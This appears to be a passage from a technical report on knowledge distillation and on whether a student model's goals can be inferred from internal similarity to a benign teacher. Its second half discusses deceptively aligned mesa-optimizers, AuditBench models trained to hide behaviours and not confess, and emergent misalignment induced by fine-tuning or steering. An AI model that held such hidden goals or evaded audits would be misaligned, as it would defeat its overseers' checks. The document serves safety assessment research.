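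A projector can hide a difference between the models. Suppose the teacher's activation is (x, y) and the student's is (x, y/100). A projector that multiplies the second number by 100 reduces the loss to zero. But the student's later layers receive the activation without the projector, so they get y at a hundredth of its size in the teacher.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, observed something similar in image classifiers. They put a projector on the student's logits, even though student and teacher had the same number of classes. The part of the KL loss that concerns the correct class was 0.97 for a student trained without a projector. With one, it was 0.83 after the projector but 4.34 on the student's own logits, so much of the match to the teacher came from the projector.

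Even so, students with projectors were more accurate. In one pair of networks with equal feature widths, a projector raised the student's accuracy from 73.7% to 75.1% and also raised the CKA between the student's features and the teacher's. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the projector frees the student from copying exact values. Deeper projectors gave lower accuracy (74.3% with four layers), perhaps because they fitted the teacher's features so well by themselves that the student had less to learn.

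### From FitNets to TinyBERT

FitNets introduced the approach in 2015, minimizing the squared distance between intermediate layers of the student and teacher. Attention transfer (2016) matched maps of where in an image each network's activations were strong. Contrastive representation distillation (2020) introduced the kind of contrastive training that Wu and colleagues later tested. TinyBERT (2020) matched BERT's hidden states and attention scores at evenly spaced layers.

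The early methods did not reliably beat plain distillation. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, compare them with their own loss, which maximizes CKA between feature maps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two of their pairs:

| Student's training | ResNet-110 to ResNet-20 | VGG-13 to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 69.1% | 64.6% |
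| Teacher's probabilities | 70.7% | 67.4% |
| FitNets | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| Attention transfer | 70.2% | 59.4% |
| Contrastive | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| CKA on features | 71.5% | 69.0% |

All this work judged the losses mainly by accuracy, which says little about how the student reaches its answers.

### Matching layers in the wrong order

A student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so developers must choose which teacher layer each student layer should match. The natural choice is to match early layers to early ones and late layers to late ones, so that the student follows the teacher's steps in order. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Wen and Mou, 2025) tested whether the order matters.

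The teachers were BERT for four classification tasks, BART for turning structured data into sentences (the DART dataset), and T5 for translating English into Romanian. Each student had its teacher's architecture but only three layers, or three each in the encoder and decoder for BART and T5. Students started from either random weights or copies of teacher layers. The study compared matching student layers to teacher layers in forward order, in reverse order, in random order, and with every student layer matched to the teacher's middle layer. All students also trained on the teacher's outputs.

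The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text, for the other two tasks:

| Matching | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied start | Translation, random start | Translation, copied start | DART, random start | DART, copied start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 46.3 |
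| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 33.1 | 48.5 |
| All to one | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 47.1 |
| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 48.2 |

On MNLI, students that started from random weights scored 6.1 points higher with reversed matching than with no matching, and 9.3 points higher with forward matching. For students that started with copied layers, forward and reversed matching differed by only half a point. Order mattered more in a few cases, such as SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. On that task, students with copied layers scored 92.3% with forward matching, 89.6% with reversed matching and 88.7% with none.

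Yu, Wen and Mou explain the result by the angle between two teacher layers as seen from the student's activation. Suppose the student is at (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (10, 3) and (10, −3). The directions to the two layers are only 33° apart, so a step towards one also brings the student closer to the other. They found that most of these angles were acute. This explanation works better while the student is still far from its targets, because from (10, 0) the same two layers would lie in opposite directions.

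A student whose first layer imitates a late teacher layer does nearly as well as the others. This undermines the usual explanation that feature matching helps by copying the teacher's sequence of steps. If that were the reason, this student should do badly, because it would need the result of a computation before the computation's inputs. A better score after feature matching is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned the teacher's steps. The study compared the students' scores rather than their mechanisms, so it's still possible that forward matching copies some of the steps while reversed matching helps for another reason.

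### Circuit distillation

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) applies the matching term only to attention heads in a circuit that earlier research has identified. The method also requires access to the teacher's internals and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

The teachers were versions of Llama 3 8B, and the students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In one task, entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The teacher for this task had extra training on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to strengthen the entity-tracking circuit. In the other task, the model has to say what a character in a short story believes, given what that character could see. The teacher for that task had extra training on instructions.

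#### How the heads are paired

Wadhwa and colleagues ablate each relevant head and record the model's accuracy on the task. They define the impact of a student head and a teacher head as

Δ_S = P_S − P_S(without the student head)

Δ_T = P_S − P_T(without the teacher head)

where P_S is the intact student's accuracy. Each student head is paired with the teacher head whose impact is closest to its own.

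Both formulas start from the student's accuracy, so it cancels when one impact is subtracted from the other. The method therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. For example, a head whose removal lowers the 3B student from 72% to 66% would be paired with one whose removal lowers the teacher from 85% to 66%, even though the first drop is 6 points and the second is 19. Heads with equal impacts may also have different functions, such as finding the right box and retrieving the object in it.

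#### The loss and the results

The training loss is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers plus 0.5 × (1 − CKA) for each pair of heads. CKA compares the two heads' outputs at the last token across a batch of prompts. Training changes only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of its heads, and the key and value weights they share with neighbouring heads.

| Student's training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
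|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 75% | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 73% | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| The same, plus CKA on randomly paired heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, plus CKA on whole layers | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| The same, plus CKA on mapped heads | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
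| CKA on mapped heads alone | 68% | 73% | 52% | 55% |

The teachers scored 85% and 76%. Mapped heads gave the best result in every column, and all the gains over training on answers were statistically significant. The advantage over whole-layer matching was significant in three of the four columns. The significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

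Pairing heads at random left the students worse than they were before training, so the choice of pairing clearly matters. But whole-layer matching, which used no head mapping, came within 5 points of the best result in every case. Without the teacher's answers, the CKA loss raised accuracy by at most one point on entity tracking and lowered it on the belief task.

Another comparison, in the paper's appendix, weakens the case that the teacher was necessary. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the smaller models the teacher's arithmetic training without any distillation. The 1B model reached 77% on entity tracking and the 3B model 83%, which matched or slightly exceeded the results of circuit distillation. However, circuit distillation concentrated more of the ability in the circuit. With every attention head outside the circuit ablated, the distilled 3B student scored 79%, and the 3B model trained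 on arithmetic scored 75%.

#### Did the mechanism transfer?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on the 1B entity-tracking student, using prompts it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With CKA on mapped heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CKA of mapped pairs | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Share of the 20 most important heads that are in the circuit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
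| Rank correlation of heads' causal importance with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the least informative result, because the student was trained to increase it. The rise did turn out to be specific to the mapped pairs, since mean CKA stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for 100 random pairs of circuit heads that the method had not mapped to each other. But the mapped pairs started at 0.37, so the ablation method had matched heads that were initially only slightly more alike than random pairs.

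Attention is better evidence because the loss didn't directly reward it. In the teacher, heads called value fetchers attend from the last token to the object in the box. The student's corresponding heads came to attend to the object more, but the measurement covers only the three pairs with the strongest value fetchers in the teacher.

The last two rows come from rerunning path patching on the student, and they are the only causal evidence. The overlap fell from 1.00 before training to 0.90, which shows only that circuit distillation disturbed the student's circuit less than training on answers did. The rank correlation, which measures whether the heads that matter most in the student are paired with the ones that matter most in the teacher, rose from 0.18 to 0.55. With 34 pairs, a rough 95% interval around 0.55 runs from 0.26 to 0.75, so the advantage over training on answers is uncertain.

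This is evidence of more than similar activations, but it falls well short of showing that the mechanism transferred. The rerun covered only the first stage of path patching, which finds the heads that directly affect the answer. It did not retrace the heads that supply them with the box's position. Two heads can also be equally important but do different things. The rerun also left out the students trained with whole-layer or randomly paired CKA, so it can't show whether the head mapping produced the correlation.

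The students may also have inherited the circuit. If Meta made its small Llama models by pruning an 8B Llama, as reported, the students started with versions of many of the teacher's heads. Either way, the method requires a student that already has a weak form of the ability. The loss therefore probably strengthened a circuit the student already had, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could build one in a student that lacked it.

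### Losses that preserve geometry

In *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) look for a better matching loss, one that makes the student preserve the angles between the teacher's features. They prove that a projector loss of zero guarantees this only if the projector is a kind of rotation or the student's activations happen to avoid the directions it stretches. The projector that multiplied y by 100 meets neither condition.

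They also prove that CKA can be close to 1 even when the angles between features differ. Their construction adds the same vector to every feature direction and then rescales. For example, if two features point in opposite directions, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to both puts them at right angles. Centring removes the added vector, so ordinary CKA between the original and shifted directions is still exactly 1. The shift matters for feature directions because it changes how much features interfere, but a constant shift usually matters less for activations on a set of inputs, since the next layer's bias can cancel it.

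Bhattarai and colleagues propose two losses, Procrustes distance and the difference between the two models' tables of dot products. In a test with artificial data, they optimized 500-dimensional student vectors to match 22,026 nearly perpendicular teacher vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Optimizing the CKA loss produced an almost perfect CKA score, but it left fewer of the student's vectors nearly perpendicular than either proposed loss did.

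The gains on language tasks were smaller. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a shortened BERT scored 51.5 when trained on labels and the teacher's outputs, 52.0 with CKA added and 55.0 with Procrustes distance added instead. With CKA alone it scored 10.7, and with Procrustes distance alone 11.9. When an OPT model was trained to follow instructions using a 13-billion-parameter teacher ten times its size, Procrustes distance beat CKA by at most 0.11 points on a scale of 100. These experiments measured task performance, so they don't show whether matching the teacher's geometry more closely also brings the student's causal steps closer to the teacher's.

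### Hidden states in on-policy distillation

*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends feature matching to on-policy distillation. The student writes a solution, both models process it, and the loss compares their hidden states at each token. With JustRL as the teacher and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student, the method scored 2.7 points higher on a set of competition problems than the strongest output-based method. It also trained 1.44 times as fast.

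The two models' hidden states were directly comparable because the models shared a lineage. For models of different shapes, Yang, Zhu and colleagues project both models' hidden states into a small shared space and keep the projectors fixed while the student trains. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they report a cosine similarity of 95% in a space of eight dimensions, and lower similarity in larger spaces. The eight-dimensional score leaves out more than 99% of the dimensions in either model. *SimOPD* (2026) avoids projectors by training the student to match the teacher's pattern of similarities between the current response and earlier ones.

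Matching hidden states for too long can leave a student less accurate than it was before training. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to match the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, but not its outputs. The student's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 25% to 46% in ten steps, then fell to 11% by the end of training. While accuracy fell, the cosine similarity that the loss was maximizing kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98.

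Much of the initial similarity came from a few dimensions with very large activations. Masking them lowered the starting cosine similarity from 0.88 to 0.29. But leaving them out of the loss made the final student score even lower (6%), and pairing layers by CKA instead of depth didn't prevent the collapse. Adding the ordinary output loss prevented it, but the student then scored 53.7%, almost the same as with outputs alone (53.4%). A student from the JustRL pair did not collapse, which suggests that the collapse depends on how different the two models are initially.

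Yang, Fang and colleagues therefore match only the last layer's state, which feeds directly into the logits. They phase out this matching loss over the first ten steps while phasing in the output loss. Students trained this way scored 5.6 points higher than those trained on outputs alone with the 4B teacher, and 4.0 points higher with an 8B teacher.

Fang and colleagues used a similar schedule to train one student on three specialist teachers. In their combined score, 0 is the original student and 1 is the best teacher on each benchmark:

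| What the student matched | Teachers from its own lineage | Larger teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Last layer only | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Last layer, phased into outputs | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Last three layers, phased into outputs | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Last three layers and outputs throughout | 0.94 | n/a |
| All layers and outputs throughout | 0.94 | n/a |

When the output and hidden-state losses were both kept throughout training, matching three layers gave the same score as matching all 28. Phasing out the hidden-state loss made more difference than the choice of layers, which fits the earlier finding that layer selection matters little. With teachers from the student's lineage, the mismatch in hidden states kept shrinking after that loss was removed, from about a third of its initial value to less than a fifth. Output matching may therefore be enough to align the late layers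 of closely related models, though the published curves don't include a student trained on outputs alone.

### When similarity is the training target

If a student's loss included the similarity score, a high score may show only that the optimizer worked, whereas in an ordinary student it is at least a by-product of what the student learned. Davari and colleagues trained networks to reach chosen CKA values with almost no change in behaviour, which shows that a deliberately raised score need not mean much.

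In the stop-sign models, the matching loss on ordinary road signs can be zero even though the student has no shape detector. A projector can copy the student's colour signal into both of the teacher's slots, as the stitching map did.

Developers could also match activations on odd signs while still matching outputs only on ordinary ones. The student would then have to compute shape to reduce the loss, but its last step could still use only colour, because colour gives the correct output on ordinary signs. Its activations could therefore match the teacher's on every sign while it still classifies a red triangle as a stop sign.

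An assessor should therefore judge such a student by something its training did not reward. Another similarity score is only a weak check, because the scores are related. In the artificial-data test by Bhattarai and colleagues, optimizing Procrustes distance also made CKA almost perfect, so a high CKA would have added little further evidence. Fitting a new projector on fresh text helps detect overfitting, but the new projector can compensate for the same differences between student and teacher as the old one did.

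Causal tests are better because they depend on what the rest of the student does with its activations. An assessor can ablate matched parts in both models, feed the student's activations into the teacher's later layers, or change one factor of the input and compare the outputs. The path-patching rerun is a good example to follow, and it took only about 35 minutes per student on one GPU. It would have been more convincing if the developers had left some circuit heads out of the matching loss. If those heads also took on the same roles as their counterparts in the teacher, the student would have reproduced part of the circuit that nobody trained it to match.

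The controls should use the same matching loss with the wrong targets. One control student could match randomly paired heads, and another could match a different teacher of similar ability. If their causal structure moves towards the first teacher's as much as that of the student trained on the right targets, the loss has probably improved the student in some general way.

A causal measure can also become a training target. Jacobian matching, for example, trains a student to respond to small changes in its input as the teacher does. Agreement on small changes is then weak evidence that the two networks compute the same way, so the test should use large changes, such as replacing the octagon with a triangle.

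## Inferring a student's goals from a benign teacher

Suppose a teacher has behaved well and its student resembles it internally. Developers would like to conclude that the student also has acceptable goals. A goal here is an outcome that a model is disposed to bring about across situations, including ones it didn't meet in training. The inference rests on four premises:

1. The teacher is benign, meaning that it has no goals its developers would object to.
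2. The student's internals match the teacher's on the inputs that researchers tested.
3. Whatever fixes a model's goals lies within what the researchers compared.
4. The match also holds on new inputs.

If an assessor gave each premise a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. The other 34% is the chance that at least one premise is false. The student could still have good goals in that case, so 34% isn't the chance that it has a bad goal.

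### How a trained model could have its own goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a goal that nobody specified. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches through weights. The network it produces might also be an optimizer, for example if the network predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is what training rewards, and the mesa-objective is what the network uses to choose between plans.

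We can't tell from good results alone whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its input–output behaviour, which is a good reason to look inside a student.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, the agent might go to either. The paper calls a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably on other data.

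The same thing could happen in distillation. Suppose the teacher scores a destination as 1 × door + 0 × red, and the student scores it as 0 × door + 1 × red. Both could represent doors and redness identically in every possible maze, and their goals would differ only in the weights that a later step applies to those two features.

A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective only as a means to another end. A student like this would have a reason to match its teacher during training but might stop afterwards.

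It is unclear how often training produces mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. A model could have a consistent disposition without performing any search, and that disposition would count as a goal under the definition used here.

### How well can anyone check the teacher?

An audit can miss a hidden behaviour even when the auditor knows there is one to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations written by a version of Claude Sonnet playing a model with that behaviour. The second group are therefore students distilled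 from a teacher with a known fault. Further training taught all 56 models not to confess.

An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
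| Many generated prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which use the models' internals, did worse than the best black-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the distilled models, which had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best black-box tools also helped much less with the distilled models, and hardly at all after the stronger training against confession. The distilled models were therefore the hardest to audit.

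A more capable auditor might do better. Success also varied widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. A real auditor also has the disadvantage of not knowing whether there is anything to find.

Checking the teacher's own preferences may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues moved statements about loving bears from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start. The teacher's preference for bears stayed about as strong, but its students picked up much less of it. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as its expressed preferences.

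A teacher may also be benign only because it is too slow or too weak to do harm. A faster student with the same goals could then be dangerous.

### Which inputs does the match cover?

Students often fail to match even their teachers' outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found surprisingly large differences between teachers' and students' predictions, even when the student had the capacity to match its teacher perfectly. The paper attributes this largely to difficulties in optimization. It also found that a closer match doesn't always make a student generalize better, so developers who choose the student with the best test score may not get the one most like its teacher.

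When the internals match, the number of inputs compared limits what researchers can infer. Suppose the student departs from its teacher on one input in 100,000. A comparison on 1,000 random inputs would have a 99% chance of missing every such input. Researchers would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, they would be assuming that deployment resembles the test data. A goal that becomes active only when the model has new powers or less supervision might never show up in a comparison on ordinary text.

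The *AuditBench* models show how a difference can stay hidden in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each distilled model on 3,000 demonstrations of the hidden behaviour and added 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal on most inputs. Some of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts.

### The case for the inference

The inference is most convincing when a student starts from its benign teacher's weights and changes little during training. Any goal the teacher lacked would then have to come from those changes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation hardly changed how often students used most of their features. If a new goal mostly uses features the teacher already has, tools built for the teacher should be able to detect it.

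Research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour such as writing insecure code makes a model malicious on unrelated questions, gives some support for this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers about code, health, law and other subjects. They tested the resulting models with 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

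To find the internal cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that they had trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, before any of this fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

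The feature's activity also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found a feature with the opposite role. The activity of this "assistant persona" feature had fallen the most in the misaligned models relative to controls, and steering the misaligned models back towards it reduced their misalignment scores to below 1%.

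Smaller models provide similar evidence. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code. In each model's last layer, a single direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% success. Subtracting it reduced the unwanted spread of code into other answers by 21 to 51 percentage points, so the direction contributed to the behaviour.

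A student that starts with its teacher's weights, changes little, and shows no increase along known harmful directions is probably safer than one we know nothing about. Probes built on a teacher can work even on unrelated models, so they should be especially reliable on a student that began as a copy.

Wang and colleagues note, however, that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and studied only a short period of fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three related ones were still among the top 100. An assessor could examine 100 features by hand, but would still have to recognize which ones mattered.

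### The case against it

Similarity scores can miss the part of a model that determines its goals. A goal might depend on a low-variance direction, and CKA barely changes when a student loses one. CKA can also miss a change that affects every input.

Suppose the student is identical to its teacher except that someone adds the same steering vector to every activation at one layer. Centring removes the vector, so at that layer the two models would have a CKA of exactly 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0. But a constant vector can change a model's behaviour, as adding the toxic persona direction did. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering can cause emergent misalignment. Distillation can produce a shift like this. Blank and colleagues report that the students in subliminal learning acquired much of their new trait as a single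 vector.

The difference might show up in later layers, because attention heads and MLPs respond to the added vector in ways that depend on the input. When student and teacher share coordinates, researchers can check more directly by subtracting the teacher's average activation from the student's and seeing whether the result points along any known harmful direction.

A small amount of training can also have a large effect on behavior. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5%. A small update during distillation therefore doesn't establish that the student's goals are unchanged. The health advice also didn't fully repair the model, which was still more likely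 at the end of training to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

These results would be easier to use if all misalignment shared one direction. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* explains that researchers could then intervene in one place, without listing every form of misbehaviour. But if insecure code, hostility to people and power-seeking each use different representations, researchers would have to find and correct each one, and could never be sure they had found them all.

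The evidence from GPT-4o falls between these possibilities. The toxic persona feature affected misalignment in models trained on many kinds of bad data. It increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so checking one feature is not enough.

The student may also have dispositions from its own earlier training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* treats the pretrained model as one of three basic influences on emergent misalignment, along with the training data and the course of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining models learn a range of personas, which later training can strengthen.

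Fine-tuning on benign data can make a model's existing problem worse. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on benign text written by people amplified this behaviour. The text didn't come from a teacher network, so the experiment isn't a direct test of distillation.

A student with random starting weights would avoid this problem, because it has no goal to keep from earlier training. It might learn only the persona the teacher displays. But it also lacks the shared weights that make the case for the inference strongest.

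### Christiano's hopes for distillation

Iterated amplification depends on distillation preserving the aims of a slow, closely supervised system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the proposal, agrees that a perfect imitation of a person would have only that person's properties, but he doubts that developers can produce one. Imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it, since a person imitating a pocket calculator would need all of its abilities as well as their own.

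Yudkowsky's main concern is how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact, which depends on the type of error. A student that behaved like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would be almost as trustworthy as Christiano. But if the student were only similar enough that human judges couldn't tell it apart from him, it could have any harmful property those judges can't detect.

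He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Similarly, a distillation loss measures the size of the student's errors, not whether they serve some other purpose.

Christiano also considers perfect imitation implausible and doesn't rely on it. He thinks harmful aims result from specific optimization pressures. He hopes to start with weak agents that aren't optimizing for anything harmful, combine them in ways that add capability without adding such pressures, and repeat the process.

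He proposes two further safeguards. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer understands the student's thinking well enough to recognize actions with harmful side effects, perhaps because the two share some weights. The second is reliability, which means finding the situations where a student would behave badly, or showing that there are none. He regards both as hard problems and has said he would lose most of his hope if either proved impossible.

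Yudkowsky also questions whether the teacher would be benign. He argues that a large group of well-meaning people could carry out a calculation that none of them understood, and their good intentions wouldn't affect its result. Christiano replies that his argument doesn't assume that good parts always make a good whole. He thinks the disagreement is partly about whether people can break difficult thinking into smaller pieces, which is an empirical question he would like to test on simple tasks.

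Better comparisons of student and teacher internals could help with Christiano's safeguards, but they don't settle this dispute. An overseer would need to identify what the student is trying to achieve, and can't identify that from a high similarity score.

### When the teacher is a person with helpers

There is a further difficulty in applying these comparisons to iterated amplification. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes each round as

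A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is a person, A[n] is the current model, and Amplify(H, A[n]) is the person working with many copies of that model. The next model, A[n+1], is the student. Its teacher is the whole arrangement, which includes a human brain and perhaps hundreds of separate model calls. No single network produces the teacher's answers, so there is no teacher activation matrix for CKA and nothing to put in the teacher's slot of a crosscoder.

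Researchers could still compare A[n+1] with A[n], since both are networks and may share weights. This would show what training changed, but not whether the student had learned the person's judgement, because A[n] answered only the smaller questions, and the person decided which to ask and how to combine the answers.

Researchers can also compare the written record of those questions and answers. Suppose the person has to decide whether a company should sign a contract. One helper reports whether the company can cancel the contract, and another reports whether the contract limits the company's liability. The person recommends signing only if both answers are yes.

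Researchers could first train probes to check whether the student represents each answer. They could then change "can cancel" to "can't cancel" in the record and ask the person to decide again. In the student, they would patch in the corresponding activation from a contract that can't be cancelled. If the student's recommendation changed whenever the person's did, across many contracts and both kinds of answer, that would be evidence that the student combines the information as the person does.

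They could also change facts in the contract itself and compare the final recommendations. This requires no access to either system's internals. Both tests should include cases where the person's aims conflict with something easier to learn. For instance, if the person usually recommends the cheaper contract, the tests should include cheap contracts that would harm the company.

The record leaves out much of what matters about the person, including why they chose those questions and what would have made them ignore a helper's advice. The student may also have only one pass to reach an answer that took the teacher hundreds of steps. It could learn a shorter method that serves the same aim, so its intermediate steps might be very different from the teacher's even if distillation succeeds.

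### How much should a result change the assessor's mind?

The value of a test depends on how often students with a different goal would pass it. Suppose an assessor believes that 5% of students like this one have a different goal from their teacher. Of 1,000 such students, 50 would have a different goal and 950 would have the same one.

The first check is whether the student's internals score as highly similar to the teacher's. In this invented example, 90% of students with the teacher's goals have a high score, as do 80% of students with different goals. The second check is a causal test on unusual inputs, which 90% of the same-goal students pass, compared with 10% of the others.

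| Check | Different-goal students that pass | Same-goal students that pass | Chance of a different goal after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 40 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Causal test | 5 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 0.6% | 32% |

Of the 895 students with a high similarity score, 40 have a different goal, so a high score lowers the probability of a different goal only from 5% to 4.5%. Among the 860 students who pass the causal test, 5 have a different goal, or 0.6%. It would take about 19 independent high similarity scores to match the evidence from one pass on the causal test. Real scores are far from independent, because CKA and Procrustes distance often use the same activations.

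The starting estimate matters too. If half of all such students had a different goal from their teacher's, 10% of those that passed the causal test would still have a different goal.

To find the pass rates, an assessor would have to train some students to have a known different goal, leave others alone, and run the same test on both groups. Studying only students that seem well behaved isn't enough. The *AuditBench* models provide example success rates. If an audit never falsely accuses a sound model, finding nothing lowers a 5% estimated chance of a different goal to 3.3% at the success rate for chat alone, and to 2.2% at the rate for the best tool. These figures are optimistic for a real audit, because the *AuditBench* agent had ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than goals that arise by themselves.

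### Different internals can serve the same goal

In the invented example, a student that fails the causal test still has a 68% chance of sharing its teacher's goal, so an internal mismatch doesn't prove that the goals differ. Two networks can give the same answers in modular addition when one uses the clock algorithm and the other uses the pizza algorithm. Similarly, one navigation system might search for the shortest route while another has memorized it, and both would reliably take a driver to the same place.

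A student may also behave differently from its teacher because it lacks an ability. For example, DistilGPT-2's wrong answers in the naming task are not evidence that it is pursuing a different outcome.

New situations can help to distinguish a different goal from a failure of ability. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a blue door in a maze that also contains a red chair. An incapable agent might wander around or get stuck. An agent that reliably finds the chair, even when researchers move the chair or block the usual path, can still navigate but is using that ability to reach something other than the door. Errors that keep producing the same outcome are stronger evidence of a different goal than a low CKA score.

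### What to write in an assessment

An assessor's conclusions should stay close to the tests behind them. These examples use invented results:

| Result | The assessor may write | The assessor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.02 nats on 10,000 ordinary prompts | "The student's outputs were close to the teacher's on these prompts." | "The student has learned the teacher's values." |
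| CKA of 0.95, compared with 0.94 for a control student | "Distillation added little to the similarity we measured." | "The student has inherited the teacher's goals." |
| The teacher's deception probe works on the student | "The probe detected deceptive text in the student on our test set." | "The student is not deceptive." |
| A search that found nine of ten planted goals finds nothing in this student | "We found no sign of a different goal using a method that missed one of ten planted goals." | "The student has no hidden goals." |
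| The student uses a different circuit for a task | "The models compute this task differently." | "The student has different goals." |

The assessor should say how the student got its starting weights, which inputs and layers the tests covered, and how control students performed. The assessor can say that an audit found no harmful goal in the teacher if the report also gives the audit's success rate on models with known faults. The report should label the claim that the teacher is benign as an assumption.

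If the report gives a probability that the student has a different goal, it should also give the starting estimate and the pass rates used to calculate it. An assessor who has no pass rates for students with different goals shouldn't turn a similarity score into a probability, but can still report the score as a measure of how similar the two models' activations are.
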